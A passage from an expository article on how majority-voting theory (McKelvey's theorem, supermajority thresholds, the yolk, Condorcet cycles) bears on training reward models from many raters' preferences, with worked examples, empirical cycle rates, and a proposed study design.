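An unbeaten answer can also exist in more cases when the number of raters is even. If four raters' ideal points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the point where its diagonals cross is unbeaten, because no line through it leaves more than two raters on one side. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (2026) explains that when the number of raters is odd, an unbeaten answer is normally the only one and is also the Condorcet winner.

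### How majority votes can lead almost anywhere

If no answer is unbeaten, majority cycles can include far more than three answers. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when raters judge by distance, a chain of majority votes can then lead from any answer to any other. Norman Schofield published a related theorem for smooth preferences in 1978. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed under weak assumptions about preferences that such chains generally connect almost any two answers. The assumptions exclude raters with identical preferences, including perfectly uniform blocs.

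In the triangle, four votes are enough to reach an answer that everyone dislikes:

| Current answer | Challenger | Raters who prefer the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−0.9, 1) | 1 and 3 |
| (−0.9, 1) | (2.9, 4.8) | 2 and 3 |
| (2.9, 4.8) | (2.9, −4.7) | 1 and 2 |
| (2.9, −4.7) | (8.6, 1) | 2 and 3 |

All three raters prefer (1, 1), where the chain began, to (8.6, 1). Each challenger is almost the mirror image of the current answer across a median line, which makes it slightly closer to both raters on that line.

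An agenda is a list of options and the order in which people vote on them. McKelvey's result implies that someone who controls the agenda and knows everyone's preferences can obtain almost any outcome, if people always vote for the option they like better. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes a dispute in which some authors thought the result made a science of politics impossible, while others were less worried.

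Ordinary reward-model training has no agenda in this sense. The loss adds up all the comparisons, so their order doesn't affect which scores minimize it. But the developer chooses which pairs raters see, and when majority preferences form a cycle, that choice can determine which majorities the scores follow.

If the developer trains in rounds, generating new answers with the latest model and keeping each version that a majority of raters prefers to the one before, the rounds form an agenda, or sequence of votes. Four rounds could then take a model from (1, 1) to (8.6, 1).

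This is unlikely to happen by accident, because raters would have to be shown just the right challenger in each round. Feld and colleagues point out that voters would also have to support changes they barely prefer. In the first vote, for example, rater 1's distance from the answer falls only from 1.41 to 1.35. The training penalty also limits how far the model can drift, unless the developer measures drift from the latest version in each round. Developers can guard against the problem by comparing new versions with several old ones. In this example, raters would choose the first version over the last by 3–0.

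### When no linear score can follow the majorities

Raters with linear preferences have no ideal point, because they always want more of the features they value. Majorities can still conflict. Suppose three equal blocs each value a different feature, and raters consider three changes to an answer:

| Change in features | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Blocs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −3) | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2–1 |
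| (1, −3, 1) | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2–1 |
| (−3, 1, 1) | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2–1 |
| All three together | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0–3 |

No linear score can follow all three majorities and also the preference that every bloc shares for the change (1, 1, 1). A linear score adds the effects of separate changes, so if each of the three changes raises the score, all three together must raise it too, even though they leave every bloc worse off. For example, weights of −1 on every feature would follow the three majorities but lower the score for (1, 1, 1).

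Applying the four changes one after another to the same answer leads back to that answer. The majority votes therefore form a cycle, and no score can agree with all four. If each change instead separates two answers to a different prompt, there is no cycle. A model that could score every answer independently would then match all four votes, but a linear model still couldn't.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives an exact test. A linear score can follow a set of preferences unless one or more of the preferred changes, with repeats allowed, add up to no change in any feature. In the example, the four changes add up to (0, 0, 0). If the answers' features are in general position, with no special alignment among them, a linear score can always follow cycle-free preferences unless the answers outnumber the features by more than one. A model with 768 features could follow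 any cycle-free majorities among 769 such answers, but reward models usually train on many more.

The conflict can't arise with only two features if every rater values both. Raters then differ only in how much of one feature they would give up for the other. These exchange rates lie on a single scale, and with an odd number of raters, the rater with the median rate is on the winning side of every vote. With three features, each rater has two exchange rates, and there may be no median for both at once. This limit on what linear scores can express is separate from Hollender and Kraiczy's theorems about which scores the training loss selects.

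### Requiring more than a bare majority

A developer could make an answer harder to replace by requiring a challenger to win more than a simple majority. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that some answer always survives if a challenger needs more than d/(d + 1) of the votes, where d is the number of dimensions. His result covers raters who prefer answers closer to their own ideal. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, studied voting rules ranging from simple majority to unanimity.

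In the triangle, Greenberg's rule requires more than two thirds of the votes, so a challenger needs all three raters' votes. Any answer inside the triangle can't be beaten, because moving it takes it further from at least one rater. This protects the developer from the four-vote chain but doesn't determine which answer in the triangle to train toward. In many dimensions, the rule also nearly gives each rater a veto.

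Caplin and Nalebuff obtained a much lower threshold by making an assumption about how opinions are spread. Their target is the mean ideal point. If ideal points are spread evenly over a region without holes or dents, the largest share of the vote that any challenger can win against the mean is at most

1 − (d / (d + 1))^d

| Dimensions | Greenberg's threshold | Limit for evenly spread opinion |
|---|---|---|
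| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.0% |

Opinion can be spread unevenly. If the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for a bell curve, the limit is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, in any number of dimensions, so a 64% requirement is enough.

Separated blocs break the assumption, because a density with a concave logarithm can have only one peak. With three equal blocs at the corners of the triangle, the mean is (1.33, 1.33), which loses to (1.33, 1) by two blocs to one, or 67% of the vote. With eleven equal blocs placed symmetrically in ten dimensions, a challenger can always win ten of them. Greenberg's threshold therefore can't be lowered without an assumption about how opinion is spread.

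Even when the assumption holds, the developer has to accept that 60% of raters may prefer some other answer to the mean. A supporter of averaging might accept that, but a supporter of majority rule would object that the 64% requirement protects the mean against answers that most raters prefer. The requirement also leaves many pairs of answers unranked, because neither answer has 64% support against the other, while a reward model has to score every answer.

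### Aiming for the centre

Feld and colleagues measure the pool's centre with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If all the median lines meet at one point, the yolk has a radius of zero and that point is the Condorcet winner. In the triangle, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside it, with its centre at (1.17, 1.17) and a radius of 1.17.

The yolk's centre is a possible training target. A majority may prefer an answer that is further from the centre than the alternative, but by at most 2r, where r is the yolk's radius. Suppose a majority prefers answer y to answer x. The median line at right angles to the line from x to y must then be at least as close to y as to x. The yolk's centre is within r of that median line, which gives the 2r limit.

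A reward score equal to minus the distance from the centre therefore agrees with the majority on every pair whose distances differ by more than 2r. The same limit slows outward drift. In the triangle, each vote can move the answer at most 2.34 points further from the centre, so moving it 100 points from the centre takes at least 43 votes. Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to produce fairly central outcomes.

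How useful this is depends on the pool of raters. Suppose 400 raters are drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points in every direction. The panel's median in any one direction will typically miss the population's centre by about 0.13, so the yolk's radius will be at most a few tenths of a point. A score based on the yolk's centre would then get all but the close contests right. With three separated blocs, the yolk stays large however many raters each bloc contains. The developer also has to estimate raters' ideal points to find the yolk.

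The uncovered set also rules out extreme answers. It contains every answer that no other answer covers, where A covers B if A beats B, beats everything B beats, and beats or ties with everything B ties with. All of these answers lie within 4r of the yolk's centre, because the centre covers anything further away. For the triangle, 4r is 4.7 points, which takes in all three ideal points and much else. So the uncovered set is a useful target when the yolk is small, but it may exclude very little when there are large separate blocs. Even if the set is small, the developer still has to choose an answer from it.

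*On beta-Plurality Points in Spatial Voting Games* (2020) relaxes the definition of a winner by giving the target an advantage over challengers. For example, if raters abandon the target only for an answer at least 13% closer to their ideal point, the answer at (1, 1) in the triangle is unbeaten. If two raters are 4 points apart, no challenger can be less than 2 points from both, which isn't enough of an improvement for both to switch. However, a majority can still prefer an answer that is less than 13% closer. Ordinary comparisons also don't measure how much closer one answer is than another.

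### Deciding one feature at a time

Kenneth Shepsle responded to McKelvey's theorem in 1979 by studying votes on one dimension at a time. In the triangle, the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0), is stable as long as nobody can propose changing both caution and detail at once, because two of the three raters oppose any change to caution alone and two oppose any change to detail alone. The coordinate-wise median is also easy to calculate.

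But the result depends on how the developer defines the features. Suppose the developer instead uses the total of caution and detail, and the difference between them. The raters' ideal totals are 0, 4 and 4, and their ideal differences are 0, 4 and −4. The median total is 4 and the median difference is 0, so the target is now the answer at (2, 2). The target has changed even though the raters' preferences are the same, and the new target beats the old one by two votes to one.

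With three features, every rater can prefer another answer to the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three raters have ideal points at (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4). The median of each feature is 0, so the target is (0, 0, 0), which is a distance of 4 from each rater's ideal. All three raters would prefer an answer at (1, 1, 1), which is about 3.3 from each ideal. Taking medians feature by feature, as Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm does with raters' weights, therefore needs a further assumption about how the features relate to one another.

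Some features are yes-or-no questions whose answers constrain one another. For example, three raters might want different combinations of an exact dose and a full set of warnings:

| | Exact dose? | Full warnings? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's three answers are inconsistent, so the outcome depends on the agenda, the order in which raters vote on the questions. If they vote on the dose and the full warnings first, the model has to include both. If they first decide against including both and then decide to give the dose, the model has to leave out the full warnings.

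Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, propose accepting any consistent set of answers unless another consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and more. They prove that the accepted sets are exactly the results that voting in sequence can produce. In the example there are three: both, only the dose, and only the warnings. This gives the developer a list of defensible targets but no way to choose among them. The list's possible length depends on the kind of decision. When people combine rankings, a slight inconsistency can leave every comparison open, but the problem is milder when they select a committee or divide up resources.

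The coordinate-wise median does better if raters judge each feature separately and add up the differences. This is called city-block distance, because it is how far someone would walk on a grid of streets. The city-block distance from (4, 0) to (1, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4, the same as to (0, 0). So raters 2 and 3 in the triangle no longer prefer (1, 1) to (0, 0), and rater 1 still prefers (0, 0).

With two features and city-block distance, the coordinate-wise median is always unbeaten. If a challenger raises the first feature by a and the second by a smaller amount b, at least half of the raters want no increase in the first feature. The challenger is farther from their ideal by a on that feature and closer by at most b on the second, so they oppose it. The same reasoning works for reductions, and when a and b are equal, the supporters still can't outnumber the opponents.

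With three features, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed. Suppose five raters consider three possible additions to an answer, and each prefers the version that gets fewer additions wrong. Two raters want no additions, and the other three each want a different pair. Only two raters support each addition, so the coordinate-wise median has no additions. But the three raters who want a pair prefer all three additions to none, because including all three gets one addition wrong instead of two. Removing any single addition wins by 3–2, so two additions beat three, one beats two and none beats one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so every version loses to some other version.

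The guarantee for two features also requires the median to be a possible answer. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that any rankings of m answers by n raters fit in a space with min(n, m − 1) dimensions, under either straight-line or city-block distance. The cycle with three raters and three answers therefore fits in two dimensions with city-block distance. The median would be unbeaten, but it isn't one of the three answers the model can give.

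### How many dimensions raters' preferences have

Whether a median exists depends on how many dimensions it takes to describe the differences between raters. That number can be smaller than the number of features a language model uses to describe an answer, which may be in the hundreds.

Low-rank reward models are one source of evidence. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes LoRe, which learns a few basis reward functions that all raters share. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of them:

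reward for rater i = wᵢ₁ · V₁ + wᵢ₂ · V₂ + … + wᵢ_K · V_K

The V's are the K shared functions and the w's are rater i's weights. In the original version of LoRe, the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. PAL, a method from 2024, instead gives each rater an ideal point in a learned space. In its basic version, that ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototype points.

If two basis functions or two prototypes are enough to represent raters' preferences, there is a usable median however many features the answers have. Each rater's two weights sum to 1, so raters differ in only one dimension. For any pair of answers, raters whose first weight is above some cut-off prefer one answer, and those below it prefer the other. With an odd number of raters, the rater with the median weight is therefore always in the majority, and that rater's ranking is the majority ranking. With three basis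 functions, raters differ in two dimensions and majority preferences can form a cycle, for example when three blocs of raters each value a different feature.

Freedman cites several methods that describe a varied group of raters with a few basis functions. In one study, ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. These results are encouraging for a median target, but the evidence that preferences have few dimensions is weaker than it seems. The developer chooses the number of basis functions, and a few comparisons per person can't reveal many separate kinds of disagreement. A model can also predict most choices well while missing a dimension that matters on contested prompts.

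Freedman's experiments use simulated raters with weights on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority, so they don't measure how many dimensions real raters need. The experiments also allow negative weights, which removes the guarantee for two basis functions because raters can then want to move in three conflicting directions within a plane.

Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work on politics in which spaces with few dimensions and straight-line distances fit people's preferences poorly. Their theorem also explains why rankings of only a few options can't show whether such a space fits. Each election in the Habermas Machine data covers only four statements, so three dimensions are always enough to reproduce its rankings, whatever people prefer.

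A better test would use many comparisons per rater across many prompts. The developer could fit models with one, two, three or more basis functions and check how well each predicts held-out comparisons. If a third function doesn't improve the predictions and the weights aren't negative, the rater with the median weight is a reasonable target. If it does, cycles are possible, but the developer would have to count them in real rankings to know how common they are.

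## How often majorities run in a circle among raters

Majority cycles are possible when raters differ in more than one dimension, and McKelvey's theorem shows that they can include almost any answer. But a developer works with a limited set of answers and a particular pool of raters. In mathematical models, a cycle is nearly certain when there are enough answers, yet election records contain hardly any cycles. Much of this difference arises because people count different things.

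### What random rankings predict

The usual baseline assumes that every rater picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle occurs if the raters hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, one each, which can happen in six ways. The reverse cycle adds six more, so the chance is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. It rises to 6.9% with five raters and 8.8% with a very large number of raters.

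With more answers, a cycle somewhere among them soon becomes likely. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of having none shrinks exponentially as the number of answers, n, grows. For three raters the proof is short:

1. Divide the answers into separate groups of three, ignoring any left over.
2. A random ranking of all the answers puts each group in a random order, independently of the other groups.
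3. Each group therefore avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, and all of them do so with probability (17/18)^(n/3), with n/3 rounded down.

The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 44% with 30 answers, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. The true figures are higher, because the proof uses only ten of the 4,060 groups of three that 30 answers contain.

The same argument works for larger panels, except those with four raters, which can't produce a three-way cycle without ties. Each of the cycle's three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, but a consistent rater can support only two of the three, so four raters supply at most eight. For panels of four, Liu and colleagues use groups of four answers.

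Random rankings are an unrealistic model of a rater pool, because if all rankings are equally common in the population, every pair of answers splits it 50–50, and any majority on a panel is due to chance in who is on it. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to a more realistic model in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a weight, and an answer with twice the weight of another beats it two thirds of the time. In the whole population, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher weight, so majorities never form a cycle. A small panel can still produce a cycle by chance, and almost certainly will if there are enough answers.

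If there are five raters and the best answer has ten times the weight of the worst, the bound in the proof guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle only with about 160 trillion answers. The real chance may be far higher than the bound, but the theorem is of little use to a developer with 20 candidate answers to a prompt.

### A cycle can leave the winner in place

A majority target needs a Condorcet winner, which can exist even when worse answers form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any set of answers divides into tiers in exactly one way. Each tier is either a single answer or a group of answers that form a cycle, and every answer beats every answer in the tiers below. If the top tier is a single answer, that answer is the Condorcet winner.

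When five raters rank four answers at random, their majority preferences contain a cycle about 21% of the time, but a Condorcet winner is missing only about 14% of the time. In about a third of the cases with a cycle, one answer beats the other three, and the cycle is among those three.

The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls as the number of answers, n, grows, but much more slowly than the chance of avoiding every cycle. With three random raters it falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it. With a large panel it falls almost as fast as 1/n. The chance still falls to zero if just under half the raters agree completely and the rest rank at random.

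### Cycles in real rankings

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) measured how often cycles occur when professionals judge AI-generated graphic design. They recruited two panels of five designers. For each prompt, a designer compared images from four AI models, two at a time, and the researchers turned the six choices into a ranking. The study covered nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography, with 80 prompts for each. No designer's ranking contained a cycle, so any cycle came from combining the designers' rankings.

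For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and four items from three larger datasets: rankings of sushi, star ratings of films, and rankings of photo-style AI images. The table also shows Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two raters on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

| What people ranked | Average agreement | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
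| Photo-style images | 0.30 | 6.0% |
| Designs: correct text | 0.22 | 6.2% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 10.7% |
| Designs: all nine criteria | 0.15 | 11.7% |
| Films | 0.22 | 14.6% |
| Designs: spatial accuracy | 0.18 | 15.0% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 21.1% |

The designers' majority preferences formed cycles on 84 of the 720 prompts, while random rankings would produce about 152. All nine design criteria had fewer cycles than expected at random. With only 80 prompts per criterion, five of the nine could still be at the random rate, but the combined results are strong evidence that cycles were less common than in random rankings. If the designers' cycles left a Condorcet winner as often as random cycles do, about 8% of prompts had no such winner.

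More agreement doesn't always mean fewer cycles. People agreed more about films than about sushi, yet the films produced more cycles. One possible reason is that films differ in more ways than sushi does. Another is that people often give two films the same rating on a five-star scale, so the rankings may partly depend on how the researchers broke ties.

These rates also include cycles that wouldn't exist in a larger panel. Suppose a population leans very slightly toward A > B > C. Its majorities don't form a cycle, but those of a five-person panel drawn from it will almost 7% of the time. In the design data, 47% of the comparisons split 3–2, so replacing one designer could have reversed the majority. The rates show how often five-person panels produce cycles, which is useful to a developer who merges labels from such panels, but they likely overstate how often the majorities of designers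 in general form cycles.

### Low cycle rates don't rule out blocs

Zhu and colleagues also infer from the low cycle rates that the designers aren't divided into factions, because they reason that factions with different tastes would push the rate above the random one. They therefore recommend one reward model for everyone over a mixture of models for different groups.

The reasoning fails when raters form two uniform blocs, because they can't produce a cycle. A panel divided three to two would have a cycle rate of zero, which would count as evidence of a shared ordering under Zhu and colleagues' test.

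Three blocs don't necessarily raise the rate either. Suppose a panel of five splits into blocs of two, two and one, and the blocs' rankings of the four images are unrelated. Any two blocs make a majority, so the panel behaves like three random raters. Its cycle rate is 49/288, or 17%, still below the random panel's 21.1%. If the split is three, one and one, the largest bloc has a majority and the rate is zero. If all five designers have unrelated tastes, they are a random panel. To exceed the random rate consistently, the blocs' rankings must tend to rotate, as in the standard three-rater cycle.

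Agreement between pairs of designers is better evidence. If three designers held one ranking and two held its reverse, four of the ten pairs would agree perfectly and six would disagree completely, giving an average tau of −0.2. Random errors would bring the average closer to zero but wouldn't make it positive. The actual averages were between 0.10 and 0.22 on every criterion, so the panels weren't split three to two between opposite rankings.

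But the averages don't rule out blocs with unrelated tastes, which would also give a positive figure. In the panel that judged aesthetics, the same designer was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and in the other panel one designer was in that pair on three of four. That looks more like a lone dissenter in each panel than a bloc. Still, five people are too few to show whether designers in general form blocs, and typography may divide people differently from medical caution or politics.

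### Elections almost always have a winner

Elections have far more voters than a rater panel, so chance plays a much smaller part. Foley and Maskin, who argue for Condorcet voting, collect results from four studies in which researchers had voters' rankings:

| Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| British organisations, mainly trade unions | 87 of 87 |
| American Psychological Association president | 12 of 12 |
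| US ranked-choice elections, 2002–2022 | 183 of 185 |
| New South Wales state and local elections, 2015–2023 | 154 of 155 |

The last two rows include only elections in which no candidate was the first choice of a majority. This makes the result more impressive, since a candidate with a majority of first choices is automatically the Condorcet winner. Only three of those 340 elections had no Condorcet winner, whereas at least 30 would have had none if voters had ranked candidates at random.

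Majority cycles are probably rare in elections because most political preferences roughly fit a left-right scale. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, ballots that favored a candidate at one end and ranked the opposite end above the middle made up only 2% of the total in one direction and 2.5% in the other. Black's theorem guarantees a majority winner if every voter fits the scale, but there can still be one when a few voters don't. The two American exceptions were a city council race in Minneapolis and a school board race in Oakland. Foley and Maskin point out that such local races tend to be less partisan.

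A developer can't infer that 99% of prompts have a Condorcet winner from the fact that 99% of elections do. Raters have no parties to organise their opinions. Their preferences may line up much as voters' do on a politically divisive prompt, but the local races may be the better comparison when answers differ in tone, length and caution. Elections also differ because people who expect to lose may not run, and some voters may not rank candidates sincerely.

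### When the voters are measurements

Some reports of frequent cycles don't involve people's preferences. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 subjects, and treated its metrics as voters. On formal logic, for example, the order is GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity. These rankings form the standard cycle, in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

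A search through sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure counts subjects with at least one cycle, so it doesn't measure how often three models chosen at random would form one. With 23 models, each set of metrics has 1,771 groups of three in which a cycle could appear. The metrics also measure things that trade off, such as accuracy and speed. Even so, in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject, which rules out cycles when the number of metrics is odd.

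*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* reports cycles on 57% of prompts, each with 20 answers from small language models. The "voters" were five reward models trained to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five voters ranking at random would have produced far more cycles, an average of 79 per prompt among the 1,140 possible groups of three answers. The result shows that judging several qualities separately can create cycles, which matters when developers combine criteria, but the 57% isn't an estimate of how often raters' preferences form cycles.

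### What training does with a cycle

No set of reward scores can reproduce a cycle, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how large the error is. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each winner's score should be about 0.69 (log 2) higher than the loser's. These three gaps add up to 2.08, but the gaps around any loop must add up to zero.

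A reward model may avoid part of the problem if it can't distinguish two of the answers. Dong and colleagues split the extra loss into two parts, one from treating different answers as the same and one from fitting a single score to conflicting preferences. A more detailed internal representation reduces the first part but can increase the second. In their tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An increase in the second part doesn't show that cycles are common, because that part can be positive without a cycle if vote shares don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula.

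Different training methods can produce different behaviour from the same cycle. Suppose 40% of raters rank A > B > C, 35% rank B > C > A and 25% rank C > A > B. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all pairs equally often | B first |
| Bradley–Terry, no comparisons of A and C | A first |
| Bradley–Terry, no comparisons of A and B | B first |
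| Bradley–Terry, no comparisons of B and C | C first |
| Copeland | Three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Stackelberg learning | A, then C, then B |

With Bradley–Terry, the same raters can produce any of the three answers as the winner, depending on which pair the developer leaves out, and the final scores don't show that there was a cycle. The Copeland tie is a warning, but only if the developer looks for ties. After training, the answer the starting model favoured will tend to remain the most common.

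Stackelberg learning trains a model to play two roles in turn. The Leader answers the prompt, and the Follower sees that answer and tries to give one that raters would prefer. The Leader therefore chooses an answer that holds up as well as possible against the best reply:

choose y to maximise the minimum over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)

In the example, against their strongest opponents, A gets 40% of the vote, B gets 35% and C gets 25%, so the Leader picks A. The Follower replies to A with C and, if asked again, to C with B. The Leader's choice matches the minimax voting rule, which Foley and Maskin list among the ways to settle an election without a Condorcet winner. These choices assume no training penalty, which would add some randomness.

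The Stackelberg model's advantage over the maximal lottery is for users who ask again. If the three groups are equally large, two answers from the model include a user's favourite 67% of the time, and three always do. With independent draws from the lottery, the chance is 56% for two answers and 70% for three. The difference arises because the model doesn't repeat answers, so a lottery without repeats would do just as well.

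The method also gives an outvoted bloc nothing when there is a Condorcet winner. The best reply to the winner is the winner itself, so in Pool B both roles would give the answer at 2, and the 48 cautious raters would never see the answer at 8, however often they asked.

With a half-billion-parameter model, the Follower's answers beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time, according to the five reward models used in training. This doesn't show that the Follower was moving around cycles, because a small model's first answer usually leaves room for improvement and a second attempt can simply be better. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the Follower was less accurate than the Leader at following precise instructions (62% against 72%).

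### Data that would settle the question

To find out how often raters' majorities form cycles, a developer would need many people to rank the same answers to the same prompts. The prompts should include contested ones, such as requests for medical advice or political opinions, and ordinary ones for comparison. The developer should keep each person's ranking intact so that it can look for blocs directly. It should also count prompts with no Condorcet winner separately from prompts with any cycle.

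Drawing smaller panels from the same data would then show whether the cycles are due to chance. If they are chance departures from a shared ordering, they will disappear once the panels are large enough to reveal that ordering. If three equal blocs hold rotating rankings of three answers, cycles will instead become more common as panels grow. A randomly drawn panel of five then has a cycle 37% of the time, a panel of 25 has one 88% of the time, and a very large panel almost always has one.

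About 200 raters would be enough to identify the majority on a pair with 95% confidence when opinion splits 56–44 or wider. Closer contests would remain uncertain, so the developer should report the margin of each majority in a cycle.

A large developer could afford such a study. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study took about two and a half minutes per prompt to rank four images and earned around $90 an hour. At that speed and pay, 200 people could rank four answers to each of 100 prompts in about 800 hours, for roughly $72,000. Long written answers would take more time to read, but most raters would cost less than professional designers.
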